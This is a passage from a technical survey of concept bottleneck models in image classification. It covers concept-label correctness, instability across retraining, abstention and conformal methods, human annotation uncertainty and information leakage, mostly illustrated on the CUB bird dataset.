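which is an ordinary linear classifier on the activations. Suppose a network has two activations, a₁ and a₂, and two meaningless concepts with values c₁ = a₁ + a₂ and c₂ = a₁ − a₂. The class predictor can recover a₁ as (c₁ + c₂)/2 and a₂ as (c₁ − c₂)/2, so it loses nothing, whatever names the concepts have.

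Schmalwasser and colleagues extend this to bottlenecks with fewer concepts than activations. A network may have 512 activations that vary in only m independent directions. They prove that if the activations lie in a flat subspace, m random concepts are almost certain to be enough to reconstruct them exactly. If the activations lie on a curved surface, the number of random concepts needed to preserve distances grows in proportion to m but only with the logarithm of the number of activations. In their experiments on CUB, Elements (simple synthetic images), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, accuracy approached that of a network without a bottleneck as they added random concepts. Post-hoc CBM, LF-CBM and VLG-CBM did only slightly better with meaningful concept names than with the same number of random concepts.

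Tapli and colleagues put a non-linear step between the activations and the concept values, which keeps the two matrices from merging into one. Accuracy with the real concepts fell from 88.0% to 82.3%, and replacing them with random strings now lowered it by roughly another 25 points. Training the model to imitate an ordinary classifier raised accuracy with the real concepts to 85.6%. With the non-linear step, accuracy depends on the choice of concepts, but it still doesn't show that the labels are right for a given image.

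### Learning a concept from other images

Schmalwasser and colleagues call a concept layer "faithful" if it predicts the true concepts as well as possible on the images it will classify. That is correctness, and it concerns the concept values alone, not whether the prediction depends on them. They examine two ways to lose it, and the first arises when the concept vectors come from a separate dataset. A general result on learning across datasets gives an upper bound:

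error on the task images ≤ error on the auxiliary images + d/2 + Ω + λ

Here, Ω allows for limited data, and λ is the smallest total error that a single concept vector could have on both sets. λ is close to zero if the concept means the same in both. The term d measures how different the images look to the network. We can estimate d by training a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier is wrong in a fraction ε of cases, then d ≈ 2(1 − 2ε). Sets that it can't tell apart (ε = 0.5) add nothing to the bound. With ε = 0.1, d/2 is 0.8, and the bound allows almost any error. The bound is more useful for ranking auxiliary datasets than for predicting how many labels will be wrong, and it needs no concept annotations for the task images.

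On Elements, d had a correlation above 0.9 with the measured gap in concept error between the two sets. The correlation was above 0.85 for CUB and Broden, but that test had only four combinations of training and test set. It also treated "upperparts" in CUB and "body" in Broden as the same concept, so the concept's meaning changed along with the images. The argument for a small λ depends on that meaning staying the same.

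In Elements, every object has a shape, a colour and a texture, so the true concepts are known. The task is to sort images of single objects into 36 classes. Schmalwasser and colleagues applied the learned class predictor and the correct rule for turning concepts into classes to the same concept values, and compared their accuracy.

| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy on the task | Class accuracy, learned predictor | Class accuracy, correct rule |
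|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, task images | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True labels, several objects that all have the concept | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| True labels, several objects, at least one with the concept | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| True labels, very different images | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
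| Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The learned predictor is almost perfect in every row, even where the concepts are badly wrong. In the second row, only 70% of the labels are right, yet the correct rule works 99% of the time, and the concept vectors point in nearly the same direction as the ideal ones (cosine 0.97). Most likely, the values rank the images well but the threshold between active and inactive is in the wrong place. If so, a few annotated task images would be enough to repair the labels. The vectors from very different images have a cosine of only 0.47, which moving the threshold can't fix.

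Grounding DINO has a concept accuracy of 0.85, but applying the correct rule to its concepts gives the right class only 4% of the time, barely more than the 3% expected from guessing. The detector rarely found these concepts in the drawings, so most of the labels it got right are probably "inactive".

### Random and systematic label errors

Models trained on a vision-language model's labels for the task images avoid the first problem, but those labels contain errors. In the table, random errors in 25% of the labels did little harm, but the model trained on CLIP's labels got only 56% of the concepts right.

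Schmalwasser and colleagues explain the difference with the slope of the loss. Let s be the concept score, c̃ the label from the vision-language model, c the true value and f_j one of the network's activations. When training on the labels c̃ has finished, the average of (s − c̃) f_j is zero for every activation. The slope of the loss that uses the true values is then

average of (s − c) f_j = average of (c̃ − c) f_j

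If this is zero for every j, training on the true values would have produced the same neuron. It is zero when the labels are right, or when their errors are unrelated to anything the network detects. If the vision-language model labels an image "boat" whenever it shows water, its errors correlate with the activations for water, and the "boat" neuron learns to respond to water.

Random flips don't quite meet this condition, because they turn present concepts into absent ones and absent concepts into present ones, so the errors depend on the truth. If every label flips with probability r, a neuron that learns perfectly with cross-entropy turns a true chance of q into a score of

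r + (1 − 2r) q

With r = 0.25, scores run only from 0.25 to 0.75. A concept with a true probability of 0.5 still scores 0.5, so the labels at that threshold stay the same, as the 98% in the table suggests. But the scores are no longer calibrated, and a threshold of 0.2 would make the concept active in every image.

To see which kind of error vision-language models make, Schmalwasser and colleagues correlated the label errors with the network's activations. On Elements, the average correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. They suggest using this measure to rank sources of labels, which would put Grounding DINO first. But the differences are small, and the correct rule did far worse with Grounding DINO's concepts than with the other two models' concepts. On the first 50 concepts of CUB, the errors of all three models again correlated significantly with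 the activations, while the errors from randomly flipping 40% of the labels did not. More training images would not remove errors that correlate with the activations, because the neuron would only learn to reproduce them more exactly.

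## Would a retrained model give the same labels, and when should a concept be left undecided?

Retraining can reverse a label. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained five joint models on CUB that differed only in the random seed, and the models gave different labels for whether one Groove-billed Ani had grey legs. The models detected concepts well on average, with none of the 112 concepts below a balanced accuracy of 0.6.

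The paper also reports a concept agreement of 95.7%, which is defined in the text as agreement between models and in the table as agreement between a model's labels and the annotations. The table's definition is probably right, because the figure is an average over single models, not pairs, and is close to the usual concept accuracy on CUB. If so, each model gets about 4.8 labels wrong per photograph. Two models disagree about a concept only when exactly one of them is wrong, so they differ on at most 9.6 labels per photograph on average, and on fewer if they make the same mistakes.

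### Swapping the halves of two models

If a high "grey leg" score means the same thing in two models, the concept predictor of one should work with the class predictor of the other. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez tried all 20 such swaps among their five models. Species accuracy fell by 0.49 points, from 70.7% for the original models to 70.2% for the swapped ones.

The drop varied between pairs (standard deviation 2.65), mostly because one concept predictor was weaker than the other four. Accuracy was 67.5% when this predictor was paired with its own class predictor, and about 71% when the same class predictor was paired with each of the others. Accuracy depended on the quality of the concept predictor and hardly at all on whether the concept and class predictors came from the same model.

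A class predictor could also pass this test by counting the active concepts, regardless of which ones they are. To rule that out, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez gave the class predictors the true annotations with the concepts in a scrambled order. Accuracy fell from almost 100% to 0.5%, the rate expected from guessing among 200 species.

Swapping can't reveal mistakes that all the models share. It can also miss unstable labels, because the class predictor adds up contributions from 112 concepts, and changing one label often leaves the predicted species the same.

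### Five scores for one leg

The five "grey leg" scores for the Groove-billed Ani have a mean of 0.52. Entropy measures the uncertainty in a score p:

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

It is zero when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.69 at p = 0.5.

| Model | Score for "grey leg" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
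| Average | 0.52 | 0.22 |

The entropy of the mean score, H(0.52), is 0.69. It splits into two parts:

0.69 (total) = 0.22 (average within each model) + 0.47 (disagreement between models)

About two thirds of the uncertainty therefore comes from disagreement between the models. If all five had scored 0.52, the total uncertainty would be the same but the disagreement would be zero. Researchers call the disagreement epistemic uncertainty, and more training data could reduce it. The rest is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data. A user with only one of these models can't separate the two kinds. Most users would see a confident label, because four of the five scores are below 0.05 or above 0.95.

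The five models together misclassified the bird as a Shiny Cowbird, another dark species. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez blame the leg colour. When they set the "grey leg" score to 0.52 in every model, disagreement about the species fell by 0.18. But the models also disagreed about the "all-purpose" bill shape, with scores of 0.03, 0.42, 0.95, 0.03 and 0.93. The two models most confident about the grey leg were also the most confident about this bill shape. Their scores may fit a different species, in which case leg colour explains only part of the mistake.

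Such splits are uncommon. The average disagreement across all photographs and concepts was 0.033. The average would be the same if, in each photograph, one model in five confidently contradicted the others on about seven of the 112 concepts and all five agreed on the rest. Any two models' lists would then differ in about three labels.

Disagreement between the models is also a useful warning of mistakes. The more the models disagreed about a photograph's concepts, the more they tended to disagree about its species (a rank correlation of 0.93), and more disagreement about the species went with more mistakes (0.46). Averaging the five models raised species accuracy to 77.6%, about seven points above a single model, so much of the variation between seeds is noise that averaging removes.

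### Weaker concept training

These CUB models were trained with the concept loss at full weight, λ = 1. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez lowered λ only on the drawings of coloured shapes, which the models sorted into five classes by shape and colour. They also tested a remedy that trains one concept predictor with five class predictors at once. Each class predictor receives the concept scores with a random 20% set to zero. If a neuron carries a signal that only one class predictor can use, that signal then does little to reduce the training loss.

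| λ | Class predictors in training | Correct class | Correct class after a swap | Concept agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 1 | five | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| 0.1 | one | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.1 | five | 100% | 48.6% | 62.3% |
| 0.01 | one | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |
| 0.01 | five | 100% | 27.1% | 52.9% |

At λ = 0.01, swapping halves between the ordinary models cut their accuracy to 20.5%, about what guessing would give, because each model encoded the class differently in the ten scores. A few swapped pairs worked by luck, which explains the standard deviation of 24.5 points.

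The concept agreement is even worse than it looks, because marking all ten concepts "inactive" would be right 60% of the time. Every drawing has one of three shapes, one of three colours, one of two sizes and one of two positions, so four of the ten concepts are present. With λ = 0.1, the remedy nearly doubled accuracy after a swap, but its concept labels were hardly better than marking everything inactive, so it can't replace concept annotations.

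### Labels that flip after a tiny change to the image

A label can also change without retraining. Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, altered the pixels of CUB photographs by amounts too small to notice, to push active concepts below a score of 0.5 while keeping the predicted species the same. This removed 66% of the targeted concepts in a joint model and 56% in a sequential one. A standard attack that ignored the concept scores removed only 1%, so the higher rates apply to deliberate attacks on concepts and are little evidence of how ordinary image noise affects the labels.

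Another attack both removed and added concepts. In the joint model, the lists of active concepts before and after the attack had a Jaccard index of 0.20. If each list contained 22 concepts, they would share about seven. Sinha and colleagues then trained models on altered images with the correct concept annotations, which cut the share of removed concepts to between 23% and 32%. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) credits them with the first such attacks on images and lists robustness to small changes among the properties concept-based models should have.

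### A band between two thresholds

The simplest way to report doubt is to use two thresholds and call everything between them "undecided". According to *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), Chow worked out in 1970 when a classifier should abstain if abstaining has a cost. If "undecided" costs u, and C_FN and C_FP are again the costs of a miss and a false alarm, "undecided" is the cheapest label for a concept with a calibrated probability p when

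u / C_FN < p < 1 − u / C_FP

If misses and false alarms both have a penalty of 1 and "undecided" has a penalty of 0.25, the band runs from 0.25 to 0.75. If the penalty for a miss rises to 5 and the penalty for "undecided" rises to 0.5, the band runs from 0.1 to 0.5. The band disappears when the penalty for "undecided" is too high, which happens at 0.5 if both mistakes have a penalty of 1.

*Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) describes the trade-off between coverage, the fraction of cases that get an answer, and risk, the average error among those cases. For the invented neuron that scored 1,500 photographs, a single threshold of 0.5 gives 120 wrong labels, a risk of 8% at full coverage. A band from 0.25 to 0.75 leaves the 200 photographs with scores of 0.3 or 0.7 undecided. Coverage falls to 87%, and 60 of the remaining 1,300 labels are wrong, a risk of 4.6%.

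The gain in precision can be large on real photographs too. In the ordinary bottleneck that Panousis and Marcos tested, leaving scores between 0.5 and 0.7 undecided would raise the precision of the active labels from 0.65 to 0.77, but it would also remove about half of those labels.

But an undecided band on one model's scores does little about label differences caused by the random start. For the ani's leg, a band from 0.25 to 0.75 would make the label undecided in one of the five models, active in two and inactive in two. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, explain that the usual rules for abstaining account only for ambiguity in the data, which is justified when there is enough training data to make the model's uncertainty from limited data negligible. Their predictor instead abstains when its expected performance is much worse than that of the best possible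 predictor. CUB has only about 30 training photographs per species, so uncertainty from limited data matters there. With several trained models, a simple rule is to mark a concept "undecided" whenever their labels differ.

### Getting the uncertainty from one network

Training five networks is expensive, so several methods estimate the uncertainty of each concept from one. The probabilistic concept bottleneck by Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models*, turns the photograph into a normal distribution over vectors for each concept. It also learns two fixed points for the concept, z⁺ for "present" and z⁻ for "absent". A vector z drawn from the distribution gets the score

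σ(a × (distance from z to z⁻ − distance from z to z⁺))

where a is a learned positive number. The concept score is the average over many draws, and the width of the distribution serves as the uncertainty. The user sees both numbers.

For "buff leg", a photograph of a buff-legged bird was near z⁺ and one of a red-legged bird was near z⁻. Two photographs with hidden legs had wider distributions between the two points. When Kim and colleagues sorted the CUB test photographs into ten groups by uncertainty, the groups with higher uncertainty had lower concept accuracy. Covering a patch in the middle of a photograph raised the model's uncertainty more often than it raised that of an ordinary bottleneck or a CEM. The model's species accuracy was about one percentage point higher than an ordinary bottleneck's, and its concept accuracy was the same.

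The extra number doesn't correct any labels by itself. *ReCAP* (Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues, 2026) reports that, averaged over five sets of medical images, 50.0% of an ordinary bottleneck's explanations contained no wrong concept, compared with 43.5% of the probabilistic one's.

Their own method runs the network many times, with a random set of neurons switched off each time, and measures how much each concept score varies. If a score varies by more than the threshold set for that concept, the method withholds the label. The last column of this table can be derived from the other three.

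| Images | Errors before abstaining | Labels kept | Errors among kept labels | Errors among withheld labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 18.3% | 70.4% | 11.0% | 36% |
| Breast ultrasound | 23.3% | 59.6% | 9.6% | 43% |
| Skin | 20.6% | 84.4% | 13.7% | 58% |
| Knee X-rays | 6.8% | 79.8% | 2.4% | 24% |
| Blood cells | 8.2% | 75.9% | 2.7% | 25% |

Abstaining cut the error rate by between a third and two thirds, but it also withheld many correct labels. About three in four of the labels withheld on the knee X-rays and blood cells were correct. Most of those withheld on the skin images were wrong, although that dataset has only 200 images.

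The class predictor in this method ignores withheld concepts, so "undecided" also means that the prediction did not use the concept. In a soft bottleneck, the predictor would still use a concept's score after it was relabelled "undecided".

Nahiduzzaman and colleagues also shorten the explanation. Their model acquires one concept at a time, stops when the diagnosis is clear enough, and then drops any concept that made no difference to it. The explanation keeps two concepts on average, and 84.7% of explanations contain no wrong concepts. Much of this result comes from the short lists, since two labels offer fewer chances for error than ten. But on the blood cells, the model also did better than competing methods when all had acquired the same number of concepts, so the concepts it selects are also more reliable. Among correct diagnoses, 9.6% relied on at least one wrong concept, compared with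 27.1% for the best competing method.

### Conformal sets and their guarantee

Unlike these methods, conformal prediction guarantees a particular error rate, by giving a set of possible labels instead of a single label. For one concept, the set can contain "active", "inactive", both or neither. A set with both labels means "undecided".

The method needs annotated calibration images that were not used in training. For each image, it computes a misfit, which measures how badly the model's score fits the true label, for example as 1 minus the probability the model gave that label. For a target of 1 − α, it sorts the n misfits from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cutoff. With 1,200 calibration images and a target of 90%, the cutoff is the 1,081st smallest misfit. The set for a new image contains every label whose misfit is no larger than the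 cutoff.

If the cutoff is 0.7, the set includes "active" for scores of at least 0.3 and "inactive" for scores of at most 0.7, so scores between 0.3 and 0.7 get both labels. This band is like the earlier one, except that its edges come from the calibration data. With a cutoff of 0.4, scores between 0.4 and 0.6 get no label. This happens when the labels at a threshold of 0.5 are right more than 90% of the time, as with a typical concept on CUB. To get sets with both labels for such a concept, the target has to be higher than the neuron's accuracy.

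Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, state the guarantee as

P(the set contains the true value) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds for any model and any distribution of images, as long as the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Photographs from a new camera or region may break this condition. With class-level annotations, the guarantee again applies to the species rather than the photograph.

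The probability is an average over images, so it doesn't give the chance that the label for a particular photograph is right. Suppose the target is 90% and half of the sets contain both labels. Those sets are always right, so the single labels need to be right only 80% of the time. The sets can also meet the target while being wrong for every photograph that shows a rare concept. If 8% of birds have grey legs and the neuron gives every photograph a score of 0.08, every set is {inactive}, which is right 92% of the time but wrong for every bird with grey legs. Calibrating separately on photographs that show grey legs would fix this, but CUB has few validation photographs of its rarest concepts.

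A user who wants a guarantee for the whole list needs stricter sets. One safe method divides the permitted error equally among the k concepts. For a 90% chance that all 112 sets are right, each set must be right with a probability of

1 − 0.1 / 112 ≈ 99.91%

With 1,200 calibration photographs, the cutoff for each concept is then the largest of the 1,200 values. If the "black wing" neuron gives a score of 0.02 to one calibration photograph annotated with a black wing, "active" stays in the set for every new photograph that scores 0.02 or more. One unusual photograph or wrong annotation would leave many concepts undecided. If every calibration image has a full set of annotations, as on CUB, calibrating on the whole list at once avoids dividing the error among the concepts.

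Bortolotti and colleagues narrow the possibilities with known rules that link concepts to classes. Their method, COCOCO, builds one conformal set of concept lists and another of classes. It then removes every concept list that leads to no class in the class set, and every class that no list in the concept set leads to. In their chest X-ray task, the class is the number of symptoms present, so a list with three active symptoms is removed if the class set contains only 1 and 2.

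COCOCO was tested on eight datasets, which did not include CUB. Four of the results are below, with a target of 90% for each set. The size is the average number of complete concept lists that remain possible.

| Dataset | Model's single list right | Size before applying the rules | Contains the true list | Size after applying the rules | Contains the true list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 47% | 5.30 | 91% | 2.90 | 83% |
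| Objects and animals | 43% | 6.33 | 92% | 5.85 | 84% |
| Restaurant reviews | 18% | 75.06 | 90% | 53.49 | 83% |
| Handwritten digits | 13% | 100 | 100% | 12.13 | 90% |

On the chest X-rays, a single list was entirely right less than half the time, while a set of about three lists contained the right one 83% of the time. This falls short of the 90% target because the method drops the true list whenever the class set misses the true class. If the rules are correct, the method guarantees only 1 − α − β, where α and β are the permitted error rates of the two sets, which is 80% here. For the restaurant reviews, 53 possible lists are too many to be a useful explanation, even if one is usually right.

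A variant lets the user limit the sizes of the sets and reports the resulting coverage. With at most two classes and five concept lists per X-ray, the sets contained the true class 91% of the time and the true concept list 89% of the time, above the guaranteed averages of 82% and 77%. These methods assume the rules are known in advance, whereas an ordinary concept bottleneck learns its class predictor from data. Bortolotti and colleagues leave that case to future work.

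Other conformal sets contain only classes. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (Zhang, Barry and Brandao, 2025) gives each class a typical list of concepts and adds a class to the set if its list is close enough to the image's concept scores. If no class is close enough, the set is empty and the model rejects the image. A rejection means that the concept scores as a whole are unusual, but it doesn't mark any single concept "undecided".

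### When people can't tell either

Most of these methods treat the annotation as the truth, although the annotator may have been unsure. CUB's annotators could mark their answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", but they gave one mark for a whole group of concepts, such as all the bill shapes. Someone who ticked "dagger" and marked it "probably" may have been unable to decide between two similar shapes or may not have seen the bill clearly.

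In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) asked 89 people to annotate two bird photographs each, giving probabilities for all 28 concept groups. This produced 4,984 sets of probabilities. About half of the photographs were ones that several models had got wrong, so the collection is harder than CUB as a whole.

Most people were reasonably well calibrated, but a few were very poorly calibrated. On average, people gave too little probability to unlikely options and too much to likely ones, often rounding to 0 or 100. As with the concept neurons, the average error looked small because many answers were correct zeros for rare concepts, such as "purple", that were easy to rule out. Collins and colleagues judged the answers against the average annotation for each species, so some apparent errors may be correct descriptions of an unusual photograph.

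They also replaced CEMs' concept scores with the human probabilities, as a user might when correcting a model. Some of these corrections led to the right species, but others turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. Training on uncertain annotations helped but didn't solve the problem. Even with the simple marks in the original data, species accuracy after corrections depended heavily on which probability stood for "probably".

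Mukherjee and colleagues later trained a model with an output that predicts when people will be unsure. On restaurant reviews, this output had a correlation of 0.74 with how often annotators answered "unknown", compared with 0.34 for a probabilistic bottleneck of the kind Kim and colleagues proposed. Disagreement between the model's prediction heads was a weaker signal, with a correlation of 0.25 with wrong predictions, but still better than the probabilistic bottleneck's 0.16.

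Mukherjee and colleagues recommend collecting more training data when the heads disagree, having a person review the case when people would disagree, and having the model abstain when both kinds of disagreement are likely. If a bird's legs are behind a branch, more training photographs might help the model guess the species' usual leg colour, but "undecided" would still be the right label for what the photograph shows.

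## Does the model's prediction rest on the concept labels shown to the user?

A concept list can be correct and stable but still leave out what decided the prediction. The class predictor in a soft bottleneck uses the concept scores, not the labels, so two photographs with identical labels can get different classes.

Suppose a model chooses between two species, A and B, from its scores for "black wing" (s₁) and "hooked bill" (s₂). It predicts species A when this margin is positive:

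2s₁ − 4s₂ − 0.5

| | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score for "black wing" | 0.95 (active) | 0.55 (active) |
| Score for "hooked bill" | 0.45 (inactive) | 0.05 (inactive) |
| Contribution of "black wing" | +1.9 | +1.1 |
| Contribution of "hooked bill" | −1.8 | −0.2 |
| Constant | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Margin | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Prediction | species B | species A |

The user sees the same labels for both photographs, with "black wing" active and "hooked bill" inactive. Photograph 1 has the higher score for "black wing", which counts towards species A. The model still predicts species B for it, because "hooked bill" lowers the margin by 1.8 even though it is labelled inactive. If the class predictor used the labels (1 and 0) instead of the scores, the margin would be 1.5 for both photographs, and the model would predict species A for both.

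A concept contributes its weight times its score to the prediction, but its label depends only on the score. An active concept contributes at least half its weight, and an inactive one can still contribute almost half. "Hooked bill" has a weight of −4 and "black wing" a weight of 2, so "hooked bill" can subtract almost 2 points while inactive, nearly as much as "black wing" can ever add.

Each score can vary by 0.5 without changing its label, so the margin can vary by half the sum of the absolute weights without changing the list. For the list in the example, the margin can lie anywhere from −1.5 to 1.5, so the list doesn't determine the species. Some other lists do, because the margin is always negative when "hooked bill" is active. With 112 concepts, the margin's range is a sum of 112 terms, so a list is less likely to determine the prediction unless most scores are close to 0 or 1. If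 the class predictor uses logits, the range has no limit.

In *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models*, Opsahl and Antun (2024) searched for pairs of images with the same predicted concepts but different predicted classes. They slightly altered the pixels of test images to change the predicted class. When a change was about to flip a concept label, their method cancelled or reversed that change in the pixels responsible. On CUB, they changed the class without changing any concept prediction in 57.4% of photographs, compared with 16.2% for a standard attack that ignores concepts. Their CUB models had learned the concepts badly, with 15 or more wrong labels in about half of the photographs. But the attack also worked on 27% and 36% of images in two sets of simple drawings, where the models had learned the concepts well. These rates are for deliberate attacks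 and don't measure how often two natural photographs form such a pair.

### How scores leak information

The concept scores can also carry information unrelated to the named concepts. Havasi and colleagues illustrate this leakage with a model that has to tell cats from dogs using only "fur" and "tail". Both animals have fur and a tail, so the true labels are the same for each. But the model can score "fur" slightly higher than "tail" for cats and slightly lower for dogs, and the class predictor can then tell them apart by comparing the two scores. Joint training encourages this because lowering the score of a present concept from 0.97 to 0.95 raises its cross-entropy by only 0.02, while the class loss may fall by much more.

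Leakage can occur without joint training. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every 4 and 5 from the data and trained two concept neurons, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts are absent from every remaining image, so a class predictor that used the true concept labels could only guess whether a digit is odd or even. A class predictor trained afterwards on the neurons' scores was right 69% of the time.

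A score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not a 4". A 9 may look more like a 4 than a 0 does, and so get a higher score, even if both scores are far below 0.5. The scores therefore preserve some information about how the images are arranged, and the class predictor can use it.

Missing concepts make leakage worse. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the class was positive if at least two of three independent concepts were present, but the model had neurons for only two of them. The true labels of those two concepts allow an AUC of 0.875 at best. The jointly trained model reached 0.999 because each neuron also encoded information about the third concept, predicting it with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding a spare neuron didn't solve the problem, because it did not reliably learn the missing concept.

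### What a hard bottleneck costs

A hard bottleneck passes only binary values to the class predictor, which removes the small differences between scores that a soft bottleneck keeps. Havasi and colleagues compared the two on CUB with class-level annotations. Their measure of concept accuracy is unusually strict, because it counts a photograph as correct only if all 112 labels are correct.

| Model | All 112 labels right | Species accuracy |
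|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, sequential | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The joint model with λ = 0.01 almost never produced a fully correct list of concepts, but named 82.1% of the species correctly. The plain hard bottleneck was 3.2 points less accurate than the best soft model. Predicting the concepts one after another reduced this gap to 1.0 point, because the model could then learn which concepts occur together.

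The table probably makes the hard models look better than they are, because they trained for 150 epochs or more, compared with 60 for the soft models, and used a two-layer class predictor instead of a linear one. On hospital records, the plain hard model trained for as long as the soft models, and its concept accuracy was the same as that of the independent and sequential models.

These hard bottlenecks also don't base their predictions on the list a user would read, because they average over many randomly drawn lists. In the two-photograph example, the list "black wing, no hooked bill" comes up in 52% of draws for both photographs. Most of the other draws contain both concepts for photograph 1 and neither for photograph 2. If the margin is a logit, the average probability of species A is 47% for photograph 1 and 59% for photograph 2. The predictions still differ although the labels are the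 same. To guarantee one prediction per list, a model has to threshold the scores before the class predictor uses them.

### How much the scores and labels reveal about the species

Saralajew and colleagues measured how much information about the species reaches the user. They trained linear probes to predict the species using only a finished model's scores or only its thresholded labels. For the CEM, they also trained a probe on the vectors that its class predictor receives. All values are species accuracies in percent.

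| Source of the prediction | Joint, image-level | CEM, image-level | Joint, class-level | CEM, class-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 58.2 | 67.5 | 72.6 | 76.9 |
| Scores | 57.2 | 52.2 | 69.0 | 69.7 |
| Thresholded labels | 52.1 | 38.8 | 68.5 | 69.5 |
| Concept vectors | – | 68.6 | – | 75.0 |

With image-level annotations, accuracy falls by 15.3 points when a probe uses only the CEM's scores. The probe on the vectors recovers the full accuracy, so the drop is due to information that the scores lack and the vectors contain, rather than to a weak probe. The joint model loses only 1.0 point, as expected, since its class predictor has no second source of information.

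The CEM's labels can even fit another species better than the one it predicts. The predicted species was the one whose class-level annotations best matched the labels in only 79.5% of photographs, so in the other fifth, a user identifying the bird from the labels would choose a different species.

For comparison, Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the true image-level annotations, without the images. The best, a small neural network, identified the species correctly 37.5% of the time. Class-level annotations make the task trivial because each species has its own row of labels, and Opsahl and Antun got 100% from them with a logistic regression. High accuracy from class-level labels is therefore not by itself a sign of leakage. But with image-level training, the joint model's thresholded labels give 52.1% accuracy, 14.6 points more than the true annotations.

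Part of this surplus may be legitimate. Annotators made mistakes, and a neuron trained on thousands of photographs can average out many of those mistakes. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37.5% as a reference point rather than an upper limit. They also note that image models may use finer visual evidence than a yes-or-no annotation records, but that difference can't explain much of the result for thresholded labels, which are also yes-or-no.

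The CEM results give a reason to doubt that cleaner labels are the whole explanation. The CEM's labels agree with the annotations about as often as the joint model's do (79.8% against 80.2%), but predicting the species from them is only 38.8% accurate. If the joint model's labels revealed the species only because they were cleaner, we would expect them to agree with the annotations noticeably more often than the CEM's.

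### Why a threshold doesn't stop leakage

A threshold removes the difference between concept scores of 0.97 and 0.95, but whether a concept is marked "active" or "inactive" can still depend on the species. Eight yes-or-no labels have 256 combinations, enough to give each of 200 species its own code, and a list of 112 labels has far more.

A neuron can leak in this way simply by learning its task well. Suppose annotators recorded grey legs in 60% of the photographs of species A and 40% of those of species B. The legs are hard to see, so the neuron relies on the rest of the bird and gives A and B calibrated scores of 0.6 and 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 then labels the concept "active" in every photograph of A and "inactive" in every photograph of B, which is the best labelling possible without seeing the legs. The label therefore identifies the species perfectly, even though the original annotation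 carries very little information about it.

Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure the leakage of a concept as

max{ 0, (I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y) }

Here c is the true concept, ĉ is the predicted concept and y is the class. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the class. If the two species are equally common, H(y) is 1 bit. The annotation provides 0.03 bits about the class and the thresholded label provides 1 bit, so the leakage is 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, and thresholding has removed none of it.

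Moreau and colleagues estimated this quantity in a jointly trained bottleneck that classifies news articles from their text and pictures. Concepts that the model detected poorly leaked significantly more than those it detected well. Concepts that leaked information about the class also tended to contain information about one another. Improving concept detection may therefore reduce leakage, although in the "grey leg" example the most accurate labels available leak almost completely.

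### Can leakage be harmless?

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is often necessary. If the concepts omit something that the class depends on, such as "scales" for recognising reptiles, a model restricted to the named concepts has to be less accurate. Leakage is benign, on this view, if it satisfies two conditions. The first is sufficiency:

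I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

This means that, once the concepts C are known, the extra information R in the bottleneck is as informative about the class Y as the whole image X. The other condition, localisation, requires the information about each concept to stay in the part of the bottleneck that a user changes when correcting that concept.

Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on CUB with only 22 of the 112 concepts. One model had a neuron for each of the 22 concepts and 500 unnamed neurons. It was trained with an additional class loss, computed with the true values of the 22 concepts in place of the predicted ones, so that the class predictor would learn to use the concepts. Its species accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck without the unnamed neurons. Both models detected the 22 concepts about equally well, with AUCs of 93.7% and 93.9%.

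The two models also gave their largest weights to similar concepts, sharing an average of 4.31 of the top five per species. Two independent bottlenecks with different random starts shared 4.45. Without the additional loss, the overlap was only 2.01. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that, by the usual measures, a leaky model trained with that loss is as interpretable as the other model.

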